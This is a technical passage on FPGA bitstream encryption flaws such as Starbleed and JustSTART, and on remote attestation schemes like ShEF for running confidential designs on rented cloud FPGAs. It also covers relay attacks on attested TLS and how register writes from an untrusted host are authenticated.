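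The team reported the flaw to Xilinx on 24 September 2019. Xilinx confirmed the next day that the flaw existed and that it could not be fixed without changing the silicon. The 7-Series brought in about 35% of the company's revenue in 2018, and FPGAs can stay in use for decades. For existing products, the researchers could suggest only partial remedies. A designer can obfuscate the circuit, or wire the board to cut power and erase a battery-backed key when it detects the attack. Using a different key on each chip also limits the damage, because a key shared across a product line lets an attacker with two boards halve the attack time.

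### UltraScale(+) outside the recommended settings

In 2020, the researchers could not mount the Starbleed attack on UltraScale(+) and described those chips as unaffected. Xilinx had moved to AES-GCM, added optional RSA signatures, and put a checksum after every eight 32-bit words so that the engine would detect changes early. The checksum was proprietary, and the researchers could only guess how it worked.

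Two years later, the group reported that it had defeated the checksum. *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022) describes four attacks. Two target the encryption and the checksum, and make Starbleed possible again. The other two are authentication downgrades, in which an attacker gets the chip to accept weaker checking than its owner intended.

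All four attacks work only when the owner has chosen settings outside Xilinx's recommendations. Careful owners can therefore avoid them, but there are many settings, and misconfiguration is one of the most common causes of security failures. For the Starbleed variant, the important setting is the fuse that requires an RSA signature, which makes the chip verify the entire file before decrypting any of it.

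Features that the owner doesn't use can also be dangerous. In December 2022, AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* warned of a "ransomware" scenario. If an owner leaves the slots for public-key hashes and AES keys empty and unlocked, an attacker can program them. The chip may then load the attacker's designs and reject the owner's. The owner cannot undo the programming because the slots are fuses.

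### JustSTART

Ender, Hahn and colleagues found a way around RSA signatures, which had looked like the solution to Starbleed. They used fuzzing, which means sending a system many altered inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. In one test, they gave bitstreams signed with the wrong key to a chip whose fuse required RSA signatures. The chip started twice in 32,768 attempts over 17 hours.

This happens because the engine copies the design from a signed file into the fabric before checking the signature. The command that triggers the check is near the end of the file, outside the signed part, so an attacker can alter the end of the file and start the circuit without triggering the check. The fuse doesn't prevent this because it governs only the skipped check.

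JustSTART requires an attacker who can change the stored bitstream or load one through a configuration port. That attacker can then run any unencrypted design, including a copy of a legitimate one modified to leak data. Ender and colleagues tried to extend the attack to reveal encrypted designs, but failed.

The flaw is in every UltraScale(+) FPGA and in AMD's Alveo accelerator cards that use them. MITRE's *CVE-2023-20570* (2024), the public record of the vulnerability, gives it a severity score of only 3.3 out of 10. The score is based on the assumptions that the attacker already has local access and that no confidential data leaks. Those assumptions suit a chip in a locked cabinet but not a rented FPGA, where the host has local access from the start and a substituted circuit could read every scan the hospital decrypts on it. The hospital's defence would be to verify what the chip has loaded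 before sending anything.

The remedy in AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) is to program the fuse that forces AES encryption. This works because the command that starts the signature check also starts decryption. If the attacker leaves it out, an encrypted design stays encrypted and cannot run, and the fuse stops the FPGA from loading an unencrypted one. The AES key does not have to be secret for this purpose, and AMD sets no requirements for handling it when the owner does not need to hide the design.

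Forcing encryption alone would still allow Starbleed-type attacks, and forcing signatures alone would still allow JustSTART, so an UltraScale(+) owner who wants to stop both has to program both fuses. Before JustSTART, an owner with a public design could reasonably use signatures alone, and Xilinx's documentation discussed doing so.

AMD cannot repair the engine in chips it has already sold, because the faulty sequence of steps is permanently wired in and no new bitstream can change it. AMD could make the engine replaceable, but some permanent component would still have to check each replacement before accepting it.

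### Moving decryption into the fabric

Ender, Moradi and Paar found it ironic that a reconfigurable chip has security circuits that nobody can reconfigure. They pointed to a design by Unterstein and colleagues that moves most of the security into the fabric. The chip first loads a small signed bitstream containing a PUF and a decryption circuit, which decrypts the real design and loads it by partial reconfiguration. Only the signature check is permanent, so if someone finds a flaw in the decryption circuit, the owner can sign a new one.

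JustSTART attacks that one permanent part. The small bitstream needs no encryption, so an owner who built this scheme on UltraScale(+) without setting the encryption fuse would rely on the check that JustSTART bypasses. An attacker could then load a circuit that reads the secret from the PUF.

A newer attack targets the decrypted data instead. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (September 2026) reported that Antonio Saavedra had used optical probing to recover a partial bitstream from a 7-Series chip as it passed from the decryption circuit to the configuration engine. The attack requires laboratory equipment and access to the back of the bare silicon, which AMD considers outside what these chips are meant to withstand. A cloud administrator could not carry it out remotely, but a provider with a laboratory might be able to.

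Decryption in the fabric is hard to avoid on a rented FPGA. UltraScale(+) chips that use RSA signatures accept partial reconfiguration only through an internal port and only with unencrypted, unsigned bitstreams. Cloud customers' designs arrive by partial reconfiguration, so the two fuses can protect the provider's shell but not the hospital's circuit. A circuit already on the chip has to decrypt and check that design, using keys that the cloud parties have somehow distributed among themselves.

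### Loaders with updatable firmware

In newer chips, much of the configuration engine is software. AMD's Versal boots from a small program in permanent memory, the boot ROM. According to AMD's *Secure Boot Flow* (2026), before this program runs, fixed circuits clear the security registers, hash the ROM and compare the result with a stored value. The ROM program then loads a larger one, the platform loader and manager, which loads the rest of the configuration. If the ROM's hash is wrong, the chip by default records the error and continues until the loader can respond. An owner who wants the chip to stop at once has to program a fuse.

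Versal offers two secure modes. The asymmetric mode requires a signature and can add encryption. The symmetric mode uses AES-GCM and requires a key wrapped by the PUF. This mode does not authenticate the boot header, the short block at the start of the file, so the chip ignores any security settings there and reads its settings from fuses instead. That is a sensible precaution after Starbleed, in which the engine executed header commands before verifying them. An owner can enforce both modes together, and a chip in either mode cannot return to unsecured loading.

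Altera, the other large FPGA maker, divides the work similarly in its Agilex chips. A permanent ROM authenticates the firmware of the Secure Device Manager, a security processor on the chip. This firmware then authenticates and loads the design.

Firmware also has bugs, but its maker can fix them. AMD disclosed that Versal's loader failed to check memory addresses properly, which could give access to protected memory. It released a patch on 27 February 2026. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* rates the flaw 6.6 out of 10, twice the score of JustSTART. Unlike JustSTART, owners can remove this flaw if they install the patch and stop the chip from accepting the old version.

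Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this, because AMD releases Versal's security manual only under a non-disclosure agreement. Starbleed went unnoticed for years even though its cause was visible in Xilinx's public documents.

### Algorithms that outlive their security

The algorithm that authenticates a chip's firmware is in ROM, so the maker can't replace it the way it can replace an algorithm in the firmware. It has to stay secure for the life of the chip, which can be long. AMD expects to supply one recent FPGA family until at least 2045, IT Brief New Zealand reports.

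The main long-term worry is quantum computing. A large enough quantum computer could easily factor an RSA number, and could break ECDSA, the other common signature method, in a related way. Its owner could then sign bitstreams in the software company's name. AES-256 and modern hash functions are much less vulnerable. Cryptography can also fail without quantum computers. Researchers have broken the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 with conventional computers, and the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms.

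Versal's first generation accepts only RSA-4096 or one form of ECDSA for its loader (AMD, *Versal Authentication Support*, 2025). The second generation adds LMS (AMD, *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 and Versal Prime Series Gen 2*, 2026). The security of LMS signatures depends only on a hash function, so the ability to factor large numbers does not help an attacker forge them. LMS combines many one-time keys under a single public key, and the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. A company that signs a few bitstreams a year can manage this, though it would be awkward for a busy website.

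Altera (2026) announced in September that Agilex 3 and Agilex 5 chips with post-quantum secure boot were shipping. Only selected versions of those two families have this feature. Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex™ Devices* shows that Agilex 7 and Agilex 9 lack it. Agilex 7 and 9 customers can build post-quantum protection for their data in the chip's fabric, but the ROM still authenticates the firmware in the same way.

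It is hard to say how urgent this is. Altera itself writes that the problem may not arise for many years. Forging signatures also does no retroactive damage, whereas breaking a cipher would expose designs that an attacker recorded long before. A hospital renting an FPGA by the hour can move to a newer chip when necessary. Because the owner of a scanner with an FPGA soldered inside can't do this, they should choose a chip with post-quantum signatures now.

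### The settings compared

| Setting | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption or authentication | Nothing | Anyone with the file can copy or alter the design |
| AES with HMAC (7-Series, Virtex-6) | Simple copying of the stored file | Starbleed, which reveals the design and allows forgeries |
| UltraScale(+), encryption fuse only | Simple copying, unencrypted replacements, JustSTART | Starbleed-type attacks under some settings; forgery by anyone who extracts the AES key |
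| UltraScale(+), signature fuse only | Starbleed-type attacks | JustSTART; copying, if the design is unencrypted |
| UltraScale(+), both fuses | Copying, Starbleed-type attacks and JustSTART | Physical attacks; designs that arrive by partial reconfiguration |
| Versal, asymmetric mode without encryption | Unsigned firmware and designs | Copying |
| Versal, symmetric mode only | Copying and undetected changes | Forgery by anyone who extracts the AES key |
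| Versal, both modes | Copying, and forgery with the AES key alone | Physical attacks; bugs in the loader until the owner installs a patch |
| Post-quantum signatures (Versal Gen 2, some Agilex 3 and 5) | Forgery with a quantum computer | Copying, unless the owner adds encryption; flaws in the permanent ROM |
| Key slots left empty and unlocked | Nothing | An attacker can install keys and lock the owner out |

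## Loading a secret design onto a rented FPGA and proving that it runs

FPGA makers designed their bitstream protections for companies that sell products with a chip inside. According to Zhao and colleagues, both Xilinx's and Intel's schemes assume that a single developer installs the keys in a secure place and then ships the chip somewhere less safe. In the cloud, nobody has that developer's role. The software company never touches the chip, and the hospital only rents it. The provider has the chip, but it is the party that the other two want to keep out, and its shell already occupies part of the grid.

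Another problem with the older arrangement, as Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *T-Edge*, is that it protects the developer's design against copying but not the hospital's data, because customers used to keep the chip on their own premises. A cloud customer has no ready-made way to open a secure channel to the chip. The developer may not know which board will run the design, so encrypting it in advance for one particular chip isn't practical.

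Another problem with the installed keys is that they only let the chip decrypt and check files. To prove its identity to a distant hospital, the chip must produce its own signature, which requires a private key. The AES key won't work for this, because anyone who could check a proof made with it could also forge one. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that FPGAs had no hardware support for such a private key.

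### How ShEF starts the chip

ShEF adds the missing key without changing the chip's hardware. It needs the chip maker's help before the chip is sold and the provider's help each time a customer rents the chip.

1. The chip maker installs an AES device key in the chip. It also generates a pair of device keys for signatures and publishes the public one through a certificate authority. It puts the private one in the firmware of the chip's security processor, then encrypts the firmware with the AES device key.
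2. When the hospital rents the FPGA, the provider's driver resets it. The permanent boot code reads the firmware from disk and decrypts it, so the private device key is readable only inside the chip.
3. The firmware reads the security kernel from external storage and hashes it. The security kernel is an open-source program that will handle attestation and load circuits. It runs on a dedicated processor with its own on-chip memory.
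4. The firmware signs the kernel's hash with the private device key and uses the result as the seed for a new key pair, the attestation keys. It also signs a certificate that links the public attestation key to the kernel's hash.
5. The firmware starts the kernel and gives it the attestation keys and the certificate, but not the device key.
6. The kernel loads the provider's shell into its reserved region.

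The extra pair of keys is needed because the kernel is loaded from storage that the attacker controls. A substituted kernel gets a different attestation key and a certificate showing the wrong hash, and it can't leak the device key because it never receives that key. The genuine kernel contains no secrets, so the provider can read its source code and check that it is harmless.

### The attestation exchange

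The kernel now waits for a request. In ShEF, the software company runs the server that checks the chip, and the hospital connects to that server over TLS, the protocol that secures websites.

1. The hospital asks the company's server to begin.
2. The server generates a random number and a fresh pair of verification keys. It sends the number and the public verification key to the kernel by way of the host.
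3. The kernel reads the company's bitstream into its memory and hashes it, still encrypted.
4. The kernel combines its private attestation key with the public verification key to compute a session key, and signs the session key.
5. The kernel sends back a signed report containing the random number, the hash of the bitstream, its own hash, its public attestation key and the certificate from the firmware. It attaches the signature on the session key.
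6. The server uses the chip maker's published key to check the certificate, and looks up the kernel's hash in a public list of approved versions. It then checks the report's signature, the random number and the bitstream's hash.
7. The server computes the session key for itself and checks the kernel's signature on it. If everything matches, it sends the bitstream key, encrypted with the session key.
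8. The kernel decrypts the design and loads it beside the shell by partial reconfiguration.
9. The server generates a data key for this session. It also encrypts a copy of the data key with the shield key, a secret that the company built into the circuit. The encrypted copy is called the load key. The hospital receives both over TLS.
10. The hospital encrypts its scans with the data key and sends them to the FPGA with the load key. The circuit opens the load key, obtains the data key and decrypts the scans.

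The session key never crosses the network. In an example with small numbers, both sides start with 5 and 23. The server's private key is 3, so its public key is 10, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 23. The kernel's private key is 7, so its public key is 17, the remainder when 5⁷ = 78,125 is divided by 23. The server then computes 17³ and the kernel computes 10⁷. Each divides its result by 23 and gets a remainder of 14, which is the session key. The host has access to 5, 23, 10 and 17. With numbers this small, it could find the private keys by trying them all, but real keys are far too long for that.

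The signature in step 4 prevents a man-in-the-middle attack by the host. If the host replaced the server's public key with its own, the kernel and the server would compute different session keys, and the server would find that the signature did not match.

| Key | Who makes it | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES device key | Chip maker | The chip | Decrypts the firmware |
| Device keys | Chip maker | Private: the chip's firmware. Public: anyone | Certify the kernel |
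| Attestation keys | The chip's firmware, at each start | Private: the kernel. Public: anyone who sees the report | Sign the report and help make the session key |
| Verification keys | Software company, for each session | Private: the company. Public: the kernel and the host | Help make the session key |
| Session key | The company and the kernel, separately | The company and the kernel | Protects the bitstream key in transit |
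| Bitstream key | Software company | The company, then the kernel | Decrypts the design |
| Shield key | Software company | The company and the circuit | Opens the load key |
| Data key | Software company, for each session | The company, the hospital and the circuit | Encrypts scans and results |
| Load key | Software company, for each session | The hospital, and the host in passing | Carries the data key to the circuit |

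The table lists the chip maker only as the source of the first keys, but the chip maker could keep copies of them. With a copy of a private device key, it could sign a convincing report for a chip that did not exist.

The kernel signs the report while the design is still an encrypted file in memory, so the report doesn't show that the circuit is running. The shield key completes the proof, because only the company and the genuine circuit have it. When the hospital receives a classification correctly encrypted with the data key, it can infer that the genuine circuit opened the load key.

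The hospital has to place a lot of trust in the software company. The company checks the chip on the hospital's behalf and makes the data key, so it could read the scans if the host passed it the encrypted traffic. It also makes a single bitstream for all its customers, so every copy contains the same shield key. An attacker who extracted that key from one chip could decrypt load keys meant for other hospitals.

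### What Zhao and colleagues could test

Zhao and colleagues tested the two halves of ShEF on different machines because Amazon did not allow them to install their boot process on its F1 servers. They ran the boot and attestation on an Ultra96, a small development board with an UltraScale+ chip. The process took 5.1 seconds from power-on to a loaded bitstream. For comparison, they cite start-up times of more than 40 seconds for ordinary cloud servers and measured about 6.2 seconds to load a bitstream on F1.

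The only part they measured on F1 itself was the Shield, the circuit that encrypts data while the accelerator runs, and they assumed that boot and attestation had already succeeded. The 5.1 seconds are good evidence that the sequence works and isn't slow, but they come from the Ultra96, whose chip has built-in processors. The team used one of these for the security kernel, and the larger FPGAs in F1 have none. ShEF allows for a processor made from configurable logic instead, but the prototype did not include one.

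Amazon's refusal is a bigger obstacle than speed. ShEF needs no new hardware, but it needs a chip maker that installs the keys and a provider that starts its machines through the security kernel. A hospital comparing cloud services should therefore ask about the service as well as the chip, because a chip that can sign reports is no use if the shell blocks the customer's requests. The hospital needs a report that traces back to the chip maker's certificate and covers the software company's design, since a report on the provider's shell is no evidence about that design.

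Other researchers have tried to rely less on the chip maker. In T-Edge, a separate provisioning service receives each chip before the cloud provider does. The service runs a program that generates the private device key on the chip and burns it in. It then publishes a list matching serial numbers to public keys. The service also signs the first software the chip loads, so the hospital would have to trust the service as well as the chip maker. T-Edge uses chips that combine ARM processors and FPGA logic in one package, so there is no exposed link between the two for a technician to probe. Shen and colleagues built a prototype on a development board and checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for possible attacks.

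*SGX-FPGA* (Xia, Luo and colleagues) extends Intel's processor enclaves to an FPGA attached to the same server. *Salus* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2024) also describes a TEE for servers that pair a processor with an FPGA, and presents it as practical to adopt with minor effort. Pairing the FPGA with an enclave on the host provides a way to sign reports, but it puts the processor back into the TCB.

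### Why the provider wants to see the design

Encrypting the design hides it from the provider, who has good reasons to object because a customer's circuit can damage the chip or spy on other circuits. In *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment*, Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues describe circuits that indirectly measure the chip's supply voltage, which dips and recovers as neighbouring circuits work. With enough of these measurements, an attacker can recover an encryption key from another circuit on the same FPGA.

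Providers therefore check designs for suspicious structures such as ring oscillators, which are loops of logic that switch on and off as fast as the hardware allows and can serve as voltage sensors. These checks work best on a readable design. *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* (Zeitouni, Vliegen and colleagues, 2021) reports that providers refuse encrypted bitstreams and insist on checking the netlist, the list of components and connections from which the design tools generate a bitstream.

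Panoff and colleagues describe Amazon's practice in 2023 in similar terms. Amazon compiled each customer's design on its own servers, checked it and loaded the result, and customers could not load a bitstream directly. A survey quoted in their paper concluded that developers had to trust the provider. This practice would defeat ShEF even if Amazon allowed ShEF's boot process, because Amazon would receive the shield key inside the design it compiles.

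Zhao and colleagues leave attacks on the provider out of their threat model because, they argue, the shell already guards against malicious customers. This is only partly convincing, because the shell controls the wires that leave the customer's region, but a voltage sensor can pick up a circuit's activity without being wired to it. The risk of spying is smaller when one customer rents the whole chip, as on F1, since the shell is the only other circuit there, but the customer could still overload the chip.

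### Checking a design without handing it over

Zeitouni and colleagues move the check into an enclave. The software company sends its design to a machine with Intel SGX, where a program in the enclave inspects it without showing it to the provider's staff. A small trusted shell on the FPGA helps load the approved design. In a proof of concept, this shell used less than 1% of a VCU118, a large Xilinx evaluation board. The enclave and the chip both handle the design unencrypted, so the company has to trust Intel as well as the FPGA maker.

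Panoff and colleagues criticise this scheme because, by their figure, compiling inside SGX takes 3.21 times as long as ordinary compilation. They also object that the FPGA maker has to keep a service running to supply the trusted shells and the data that customers need to recognise a genuine chip. They propose a rival scheme, DS+DLD, which moves the check to the software company's own computer.

In DS+DLD, the provider sends the company a sealed program that compiles the design and checks it against the provider's rules. A security chip in the company's computer records what has run and can shut the program down if anyone interferes. The program then combines a hash of the finished bitstream with a hash of the check results using exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ.

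Suppose the bitstream's hash is 1011 and a clean set of results has the hash 0110. The XOR of the two is 1101. The provider knows what clean results look like, so it XORs 1101 with 0110 to recover 1011, the bitstream's hash. The program encrypted the bitstream with that hash as the key, so the provider can now authorise the FPGA to decrypt it.

If the design contains a ring oscillator, the results change, and their hash might be 0011. The combined value is then 1000. The provider combines it with 0110 and passes the result, 1110, to the FPGA. This is the wrong key, so the FPGA refuses to load the design. If the customer swaps in another bitstream after the check, loading fails in the same way because the hash no longer matches.

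The provider never sees the readable bitstream, because a second layer of encryption uses a one-time key held only by the company and a security module on the FPGA. The design is readable on the company's computer and inside that module. The company has to run the provider's program on its secret design, so it must keep that program off the network and inspect everything it outputs.

DS+DLD reverses the hospital's problem, since the provider now relies on trusted hardware that somebody else owns. A customer who learned the expected results could attach them to any bitstream. To make the results harder to guess, the rules include some that a harmless design is supposed to break. Panoff and colleagues accept that a customer might still learn the results by probing the computer's wiring, and suggest that the provider require machines with encrypted internal connections.

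The evidence for DS+DLD is also limited. The FPGA would need a permanent security module, whose speed the team estimated from published figures for similar circuits. By these estimates, DS+DLD takes between about a third and 95% of the time that Zeitouni's scheme takes, including compilation. For designs that compile slowly, much of the time saved comes from avoiding SGX.

A provider could also examine the finished bitstream, without source code or a netlist. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) describes BLADEI, a classifier trained to predict whether a bitstream contains a Trojan, meaning a malicious circuit hidden in an otherwise normal design. Its inputs are a sample of 4,096 bytes and statistics such as how often each byte value occurs.

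BLADEI reached an F1 score of 0.91 on a collection of 1,383 bitstreams. A score of 1 would mean it missed no Trojans and raised no false alarms. In one test it caught 127 Trojans and missed seven. But the bitstreams were all variants of 23 benchmark designs, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones. Stahle-Smith and colleagues left deliberate evasion for future work, which is a serious gap in a security check because an attacker could keep adjusting a design until it passed.

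BLADEI took 16.4 seconds per bitstream on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board, and spent about 15 of them calculating the statistics. At that rate, a 19-megabyte bitstream for a large FPGA would take more than a minute. The team projects that a dedicated circuit could process an average bitstream from its collection in about 46 milliseconds, but has not yet built the complete system.

Encrypted data looks random, so BLADEI's statistics would reveal nothing about an encrypted bitstream. To run the check on its own processor, the provider would need the unencrypted bitstream, from which it could reconstruct much of the circuit. If the proposed circuit sat inside the FPGA and received the bitstream after decryption, it might be able to examine the design without exposing it to the provider's staff. Stahle-Smith and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

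| Approach | Where the check happens | Who handles the readable design | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's practice in 2023 | Provider's servers | The company, the provider and the chip | In commercial use |
| ShEF | Nowhere | The company and the chip | Boot tested on a local board |
| SGX with a trusted shell (Zeitouni and colleagues) | An enclave | The company, the enclave and the chip | Proof of concept on an evaluation board |
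| DS+DLD (Panoff and colleagues) | The company's computer | The company and the chip | Estimated timings |
| BLADEI (Stahle-Smith and colleagues) | The machine that loads the bitstream | The company, the provider and the chip | Tested on a small board, but not against evasion |

For the hospital's model, the enclave is the most promising of these. It gives the provider a real check while hiding the design from the provider's staff, and it has at least run on existing hardware. The slow compilation matters little to a company that compiles a design once and sells it to many hospitals.

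### Sending one design to many chips

ShEF's server negotiates with each chip separately. That works for one hospital, but a company with thousands of customers may want to encrypt its design once and let any suitable chip decrypt it, including chips from different makers. *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this called SAEID.

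In SAEID, each chip maker gives every FPGA two unique secrets, one for decrypting and one for proving its identity. The software company chooses chips with enough logic and memory for its design and encrypts the bitstream with a new AES key. It then encrypts that key in a single message for each chip maker. Each authorised chip can decrypt its maker's message with its decryption secret, and the message stays the same length however many of that maker's chips the company authorises. The provider stores and forwards the messages but can't decrypt them.

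The list of authorised chips can change. A chip that the company removes cannot open later designs, and a new chip cannot open earlier ones. Updating the list takes about five microseconds per chip, and authentication takes about 4.35 milliseconds. SAEID does not cover cases where a chip maker needs to withdraw a software company's credentials.

The hardware evaluation is incomplete. Debnath and colleagues ran the decryption steps as software on the ARM processor of a ZC702 development board. The steps took 191 milliseconds, so a modest processor can handle the mathematics, but the evaluation doesn't demonstrate a cloud FPGA receiving a design through a provider's shell, or chips from several makers working together.

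Unlike ShEF, SAEID also gives the hospital no way to learn what its rented chip has loaded, although it controls which chips can open a design and each chip checks the bitstream before accepting it. Each chip maker issues its chips' decryption secrets, so a dishonest maker could keep copies and read every design sent to its chips.

### Attestation and quantum computers

The quantum threat to bitstream signatures also applies to ShEF's signatures and key exchange, and to the mathematics behind SAEID. The threat to key exchange is more urgent because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it later. In ShEF, the session key protects the bitstream key, which decrypts the design. The design contains the shield key, which decrypts the load keys. An attacker who stored all the traffic and later recovered the session key could therefore decrypt the old medical scans, which can stay sensitive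 for a patient's whole life.

Switching to quantum-resistant algorithms seems to add little time. *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (Papalamprou, Fotos and colleagues, 2025) presents an attestation system for FPGAs in mobile networks and compares several sets of algorithms. Dilithium signatures with Kyber key exchange, which both resist known quantum attacks, took about 2% longer than conventional elliptic-curve methods. Results were similar on an Alveo U280, a data-centre card, and a smaller ZCU104 board. Loading an encryption circuit onto the Alveo took about 3.8 seconds, so slightly slower signatures made little difference to the total. McEliece, an older alternative for exchanging keys, was noticeably slower.

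The system as a whole would not suit the hospital. An attestation service on the rented machine hashes its own components and the encrypted bitstream, then signs the hashes. An outside server releases the bitstream key if the hashes match the expected values. But the company that owns the machine generates the signing key, and in the Alveo version the service runs on the host's ordinary processor, where it also decrypts the design. A hostile owner could sign false hashes or copy the decrypted bitstream. Papalamprou and colleagues also leave physical attacks out of scope. Their timings are still useful for other designs, since ShEF could adopt the same algorithms without the rest of the system.

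### Weights that arrive after the report

ShEF's report covers the bitstream but not the weights, which arrive later as data. The report can therefore be correct even when the model is wrong. The hospital might have the right circuit with last year's weights, or with weights that someone has altered to miss a certain kind of tumour.

Encryption prevents an outsider without the right key from inserting weights, but it doesn't let the hospital check which version the company has sent. To make that possible, the company could publish a hash of the approved weights and build the same hash into the circuit, which would reject any other weights. Checking the bitstream's hash would then indirectly check the weights too, although each new version of the model would need a new bitstream.

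A more flexible method includes the data in the attestation. *Building Your Own Trusted Execution Environments Using FPGA* (2022), the paper on BYOTEE, describes one report that includes the input, made before the program runs, and another that adds the output, made afterwards. If the circuit treated the weights as an input, the hospital could check which model had produced a given classification.

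The company also needs to keep its weights secret from the hospital, which holds the data key in ShEF's basic exchange. If the company encrypted the weights with that key, the hospital could decrypt them and keep the model. ShEF lets a designer put several Shields in one circuit, each with its own shield key, so the company could protect the weights with a separate Shield and never give the hospital that Shield's data key.

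### Reports from the wrong machine

Many services that run on confidential processors use attested TLS, which adds an attestation to an ordinary TLS connection. A hospital using such a service has to know that the machine in the attestation report is the one it is connected to. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a valid identity and a valid attestation are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

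A diversion attack sends the customer's connection to a server other than the intended one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces the problem to protocols that send an attestation in place of the usual certificate. A certificate identifies whose server it is, but an attestation describes how the server is set up, so an attacker's machine running the same approved software can produce one that looks equally valid.

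In a relay attack, the attestation comes from a genuine protected machine, but the customer's connection leads to the attacker. The attacker needs the short-lived private key that the genuine machine uses for TLS, and a position on the network between the customer and that machine. With both, the attacker can read whatever the customer sends.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) uses ProVerif to analyse seven ways of tying an attestation to the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The methods put various random numbers and keys, alone or together, into the signed report, and all seven fail to prevent relay attacks. The main difficulty is that the attestation takes place before the two sides have derived the keys for the actual data, so the report can't refer to those keys.

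The finding applies to products in use. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) records the flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. The flaw affects both AMD and Intel processors and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also lists Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered both companies' implementations vulnerable.

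How much this matters depends on how easily the TLS key can leak. The key is supposed to stay inside the protected machine, and extracting it is difficult. The official score assumes local access and a complex attack. Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can also leak through weak random numbers, copied virtual machines or faulty software, none of which requires touching the hardware. They cite a flaw that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, but they don't show that it exposed a TLS key in any particular product.

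Their remedy is to attest after the handshake, when the report can include a value derived from the connection's secret keys. An attacker with a separate connection would have different keys, so a relayed report would not match. One affected company, Privasys, moved to this method on 4 September 2026. For the vulnerable versions of Cocos AI, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures such as updating firmware and checking every field of the report, but no complete workaround.

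*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation owns the machine. If that organisation keeps attackers away from its hardware, they can't physically extract keys, and a diverted connection can't end up at a machine in an attacker's laboratory. This helps customers who trust their provider's physical security but worry about impostors. It is less useful to the hospital, which wanted protection from the provider itself, and it doesn't address keys that leak through faulty software.

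These studies concern confidential processors, so they don't directly show whether ShEF is vulnerable. Its design looks less exposed to a relay, because the kernel signs the session key, a secret that both ends share. An attacker would need the kernel's private attestation key to forge that signature. But Zhao and colleagues give no formal proof, and several of the failed TLS methods also looked reasonable until someone analysed them.

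Diversion to a chip elsewhere is harder to rule out. ShEF's report shows that a genuine chip has received the design, but not that the chip is in the data centre where the hospital thinks it is. ShEF assumes that the chip's package resists every physical attack, in which case the location makes no difference. But if a well-equipped laboratory can open the package, the provider could send the hospital's work to a chip there without changing how the report looks.

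## Keeping the host out of commands and data

An attestation report identifies the circuit the hospital is about to use, but the host still operates that circuit. Software on the host selects which layer of the network runs next and moves scans and weights over the PCIe link. It starts each job by writing to the accelerator's control registers, small storage slots that hold settings such as the address of the next input. If nothing checks those writes, an administrator can point the accelerator at the wrong patient's scan without breaking any encryption.

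Designers can let trusted software control the accelerator, build an accelerator that cannot leak secrets whatever commands the host sends, or put a guard between the host and the accelerator.

### Trusted software at the controls

Xie and colleagues trust only the processor and accelerator chips and assume an attacker can write directly to the accelerator's registers. The hospital sends its scans to an attested program in an SGX enclave. This program controls the accelerator, but the program and accelerator must first agree on a key.

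1. During manufacturing, the maker burns a private endorsement key into the accelerator and keeps the matching public key.
2. At the start of a session, the accelerator generates a new pair of attestation keys. It signs the public one with its endorsement key and sends the key and signature to the enclave program.
3. The program forwards them to the maker's certificate authority, which checks the signature and returns a certificate.
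4. The two sides agree on a shared key with the same arithmetic as in ShEF. The accelerator signs its part of the exchange, and the program encrypts its own part with the accelerator's public attestation key.

The maker's server has to take part in every new session, so an outage there would stop customers from starting work. The exchange proves only that the accelerator is genuine, which is enough for a chip with fixed circuits. An FPGA would also have to report its bitstream, because a genuine FPGA can run anyone's design.

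With the key in place, Xie and colleagues apply three rules:

1. Encrypt and authenticate code and data on their way between the enclave program and the accelerator's external memory.
2. Keep them encrypted and authenticated while they are in that memory.
3. Make sure that register settings reach the accelerator unaltered and up to date.

The third rule doesn't require secrecy, so the untrusted driver can still deliver the settings. Whenever the enclave program changes a register, it computes a MAC over all the register values and a nonce, a number used only once. The accelerator checks the MAC with the shared key.

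Suppose the input address is 100 and the output address is 500, and the program changes the input address to 200. The MAC then covers 200, 500 and a nonce. If the driver writes 300 instead of 200, the MAC does not match. If the driver replays the message later, the nonce is out of date. The driver also can't skip this change and deliver the next one, because the next MAC covers every register, including the one that should now hold 200.

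This design puts a lot of software inside the enclave. In the test system, that software included the compiler that translates a neural network into the accelerator's code, so a bug in the compiler could expose the scans. But Xie and colleagues did not have to change the accelerator's core or its instructions. They added a layer of security circuits around the core and modified the software that passes work to the driver.

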